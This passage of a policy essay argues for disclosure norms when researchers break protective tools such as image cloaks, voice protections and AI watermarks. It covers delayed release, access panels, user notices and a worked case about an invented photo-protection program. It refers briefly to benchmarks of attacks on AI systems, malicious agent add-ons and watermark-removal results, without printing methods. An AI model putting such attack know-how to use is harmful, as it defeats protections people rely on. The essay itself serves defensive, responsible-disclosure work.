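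Before releasing material about a weakness, the benchmark team considers how severe the harm could be, whether the attack works on other systems, whether people could use it on a large scale, and whether anyone can patch the weakness. The team published an overall grade for each system and averages for each type of harm and attack. It withheld the prompts, the code and the identity of the specific attacks, but kept full records for approved auditors and researchers. Because nobody can withdraw a result once it is published, the team treated every release as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm instead of the typical harm.

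Most of this also applies to protective tools. A program that strips the protection from thousands of family albums overnight is more dangerous than a method that takes an hour per photo. Maple and colleagues see a flaw that nobody can patch as a reason to withhold details, since attackers can keep using them. But for a protective tool, such a flaw is also a reason to warn users soon, because no repair is coming. The researcher should therefore disclose the flaw early but in little detail.

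Judging a release by its worst realistic harm makes sense for a tool like Haystack, but applying that standard to every tool would block almost every release, since someone may be relying on even a modest photo filter to hide from a stalker. Another of the benchmark team's questions, whether attackers mainly lack information or something else, helps identify which releases are worth restricting. By that test, withholding the code that strips Mist would have achieved little, while restricting the trained models that defeat AntiFake would have left misusers with real work to do.

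Lent and colleagues suggest that researchers who decide against releasing code should also ask whether to disclose the flaw publicly. Public disclosure is usually right for protective tools, because an artist can act on a warning without running the attack.

The benchmark team also withheld each system's results for individual types of harm, because it could not yet give reliable margins of error. That is a good rule for comparing companies, where a wrong figure could be unfair and waiting does little harm, but researchers should not hold back warnings for the same reason. A researcher who has tested only 20 pictures should publish the result and say that the sample was small.

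### Say what is held back, and until when

Some researchers delay publishing details instead of withholding them indefinitely. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, tested watermarks and signed records of a file's origin. They told the makers of the affected schemes first, and said they would hold back the most effective removal settings for 90 days. Readers could understand the danger without those settings, because removal attacks that other researchers had already published cut the detection rate for a combination of the schemes from 99.9% to 41%.

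The delay is hard to reconcile with the paper's promise to release all the processing settings. An appendix also lists some settings for the same attacks. These may be weaker than the ones held back, but a reader can't tell. Researchers who delay details should list exactly what they are withholding and check that the rest of the release doesn't reveal it.

*JECA^2* (2026) presents an attack on deepfake detectors that explain their verdicts. It outlines a plan to notify the developers, publish models that help defend against the attack, and share the full attack code only with verified researchers who accept a use agreement. The table compares these choices with LightShed's.

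| Work | Published or promised | Held back | End of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maple and colleagues | Grades, averages, scoring rules | Prompts, attack code, identity of the attacks | No date, but the team will revisit it for version 1.1 |
| Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva | Detection results | Most effective removal settings | After 90 days |
| *JECA^2* | Test scripts, defence models | Full attack code | None stated |
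| LightShed | Paper | Code and trained network | None stated |

Restrictions on releasing attack code need a review date because they can become unnecessary. Within about eight months of LightShed's announcement, ordinary image models could remove some of the same kinds of protection. A review after six months would be reasonable. If a public method by then works as well and is as easy to use, the researcher can release the code at little risk. If not, she can renew the restriction and explain why.

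A researcher may have good reason to release attack code publicly, because others need it to check her results and test new protections, and an approval process will always turn away some people who would have used it well. But she can't take the code back once it is public. If she restricts access at first, she can still release it later.

### Who approves access

In most of these cases, including LightShed, the researchers themselves decide who gets the code. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a study of malicious add-ons for AI agents, requires applicants to give their affiliation and a verifiable academic or security-industry email address, describe their research and promise not to pass the samples on. The study's authors review each request and send a link that expires.

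Sharing attack code on request is quick and easy, but it has weaknesses. A doctoral student may change jobs and stop answering. A team might be slow to help a critic who wants to show that its attack works less well than it reported. A volunteer who maintains a protective tool from home may have no institutional email address. The maker of the affected tool should therefore get the code automatically, whatever their affiliation.

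*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, from NTI, a group that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls for developers to apply transparent criteria consistently. For attacks on protective tools, a small panel could apply such criteria to requests for access. It might include a security researcher from another institution, someone from a coordination centre such as CERT/CC, and someone from a group that represents users. The panel could promise an answer within two weeks and publish how many requests it refused. Conferences would be well placed to host the panel because they already have committees that examine researchers' code.

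Many applicants don't need the code itself. NTI also recommends giving people access through supervised online services. A service for testing protective tools could accept protected pictures, try to remove the protection and return only a success rate. A tool maker could test a new version this way without anyone getting a working remover. Someone would have to pay for the service, and the expense is probably justified only for widely used tools.

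No approval process can keep code secret forever. If 40 people receive it and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

An expiring link does little to limit the spread of attack code, because people can keep what they have downloaded. Each approval for access should therefore have a purpose, and the researcher should plan what she will tell users if the code leaks.

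### Tell users what to do

A paper is a poor way to warn an illustrator or a parent, so the researcher should also publish a notice of a few sentences explaining who is affected, which past uses stay exposed and what to do instead. The Tor advisory did this well by telling people who had used hidden services between two dates to assume they were affected. The Haystack notice was even simpler, because Haystack users only had to stop using the tool to protect themselves.

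A notice is harder to write when the tool still partly works. If an artist reads it, uninstalls Glaze and posts the same pictures unprotected, the notice leaves her slightly worse off. It should advise her to keep using the tool on work she would post anyway and to hold back anything she would post only because she trusts the tool. Radio reporters can't follow that advice, so a notice about AntiFake should also address their banks and employers.

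### What tool makers should do

A tool maker should publish a dated list of the attacks it has tested, with the results. Pleimling and colleagues argue that every new image protection should be tested against ordinary image models. They also found that very slight cropping destroyed one research watermark, so the list should include everyday edits as well as attacks. A frank list shows attackers what the maker hasn't tried, but they can find that out in an afternoon, and most users have no other way to learn it.

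Makers should also avoid promising lasting protection. New readers were still coming across the Fawkes team's claim of "100% effective" years after the last update. Makers could instead write something like "this worked against the programs we tested in March", which stays true even if later programs defeat the tool.

Outsiders need permission to test the tool and publish what they find. Some detector companies forbid this in their contracts, perhaps because they fear unfair comparisons. A company can reasonably ask to see the results before publication and to have its reply printed next to them, but it shouldn't be able to block publication. A volunteer project can meet this norm by putting a contact address and a sentence granting permission on its website.

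When someone breaks a protective tool, its maker should tell the users. A notice on the website won't reach people who downloaded the program years ago. The program could instead check for warnings when it starts and display them, which requires no list of users. This matters most for tools like Haystack, because a list of their users would be dangerous.

A maker should withdraw a tool if using it leaves people in more danger than having no tool, as Haystack's makers did. That standard doesn't require withdrawing Glaze, since an artist who would post their work anyway loses little by using it. Fawkes is a harder case. It probably does little against current recognition systems, and people who believe the claim made at its launch may post photos they would otherwise keep private. But withdrawing it would also take it away from people who understand its limits, so a prominent warning on the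 download page may be enough. If merely running a program exposes its users, a warning isn't enough, and the maker should also try to disable existing copies.

### What conferences should ask

USENIX Security already asks researchers whom they told about a flaw and what came of it. It also requires an analysis of everyone the research might affect. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) points out that researchers have to identify those people before they can reason about the effects. For attacks on protective tools, conferences should also require researchers to provide the date they reported the attack to the maker, a list of what they are withholding and until when, and the notice to users.

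They should also ask whether the researchers consulted any users, and what changed as a result. Maple and colleagues had child-safety experts review their plans for results on child sexual exploitation. The experts said that results for individual systems would help organisations that respond to such abuse, and the benchmark team now expects to publish them in future releases. Consultation can't give users a veto, though. The team that attacked Glaze approached artists, but most didn't want to take part. A conference should accept "we asked, and they declined" as an answer.

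Some researchers will object to filling in another form. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, reports interviews with 20 members of the security research community, several of whom warned that too many rules could produce mere compliance, such as ethics sections written by a language model. A disclosure statement made up of dates, names and a notice is harder to fake than an essay, because reviewers can check it. When USENIX Security made ethics sections mandatory in 2025, it rejected more than 20% of papers in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing. Conferences could give researchers a week to add a missing statement before rejecting the paper.

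Conferences also need to accommodate restricted code. USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy* threatens immediate rejection for papers whose authors don't share their code and data publicly and permanently. The 2026 call for papers acknowledges that researchers may need to withhold an attack until defences are in place, but it also makes acceptance conditional on keeping public anything they supplied at submission. A researcher who wants reviewers to check her attack code may therefore have to publish it permanently. Letting reviewers examine the code through an access panel would solve this.

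### The rival positions

Some researchers would publish everything. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* argues that the value of disclosure outweighs the small added risk of misuse, and that reproducible attacks should encourage better watermarks. Full release lets anyone check a result, saves defenders time and avoids the need to decide who can be trusted. It is the right choice when an attack is so simple that describing the failure reveals how to carry it out. The same work also includes a program that identifies which watermarking method a picture carries, and releasing that program is harder to defend. The paper acknowledges that knowing the method allows much stronger attacks, and people who rely on watermarks could have learned of the weakness without the program.

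Others would publish nothing that helps misusers. They can point out that a release is permanent, and that some users have no other way to protect themselves. The experts who kept Haystack's flaws private were right for these reasons. But any honest statement that a tool fails helps misusers a little, so a strict version of this rule would also forbid warnings and leave users the least likely to know about the failure.

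There is also a case for leaving the decision to each author, who knows the attack best, and a rule written with Tor in mind may suit Glaze badly. But *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviewed 13 collections of prompts that ask AI models to write malicious code, and found that all 13 were open to everyone when first released. Each team may have had good reasons, and a prompt is usually less dangerous than a working attack, but 13 identical choices look more like a habit than separate judgments. These norms leave the final decision with the author but require her to explain it, and give the tool's maker and users a chance to influence it first.

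### A worked decision

Suppose three volunteers maintain Homeveil, an invented program with 60,000 users, most of them parents. It adds a perturbation to family photos so that trying to alter them with an image-editing model produces a garbled result. A researcher suspects that it no longer works.

She tests it on 100 photos of adult volunteers and makes only harmless edits, such as changing the colour of a coat. Using strangers' photos of their children could cause the harm that the program is meant to prevent. An ordinary image editor removes the protection from 70 of the photos. She also builds a tool that removes it from 95 and can process whole albums unattended.

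No update can protect photos that other people have already saved, so the researcher gives the volunteers 30 days. She sends them her code, her results and a draft notice. They have no time to redesign the program, but they tell her she tested an old version. She repeats the test on the current version, and the ordinary editor defeats it on 58 of 100 photos. A parents' group reminds her that schools and grandparents also post pictures. A child-safety organisation asks her not to name the editor or show examples of harmful edits.

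She then roughly estimates the effects of publishing. She assumes that the notice reaches 12,000 users and that a third of them act on it, each avoiding 5 units of harm, which prevents 20,000 units in total. She guesses that news of the failure would lead 100 more misusers to try an ordinary editor, each doing 100 units of harm, or 10,000 in total. Releasing the special remover would enable another 150 people and add 15,000 units of harm, without warning anyone else. By her estimate, publishing the finding alone prevents 10,000 more units of harm than it causes, but releasing the remover as well would turn that into a net harm of 5,000.

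These guesses could easily be wrong, and the worst realistic harm to a child is severe. That is a further reason to withhold the remover, but not the finding, because it is already public knowledge that general image models can strip protections like this one. The larger risk is that the warning backfires. If all 4,000 parents who act on it uninstalled the program and each lost 3 units of protection, the extra loss of 12,000 would outweigh the net gain. She therefore words the notice to discourage that:

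> Homeveil does not reliably stop people from altering your photos with AI. In tests, ordinary image software defeated the current version on 58 of 100 photos and an older version on 70 of 100. Photos you have already posted are at risk, and updating the program will not protect copies that other people have saved. Keep using the latest version on photos you would post anyway. If you would post a photo only because Homeveil protects it, share it privately instead. Ask relatives and schools to do the same.

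On day 30 she publishes the paper, and the volunteers put the notice on their website and in the program. The paper gives the success rates but not the name of the editor or the instructions she used. The volunteers keep their copy of the special remover, an independent panel handles other requests, and she sets a review for six months later.

If she had found people already trading altered Homeveil photos, she would have published the notice the same day. If a photo-sharing site had run Homeveil and kept the originals, she might have given it 90 days to replace every picture on its pages with a better-protected one.
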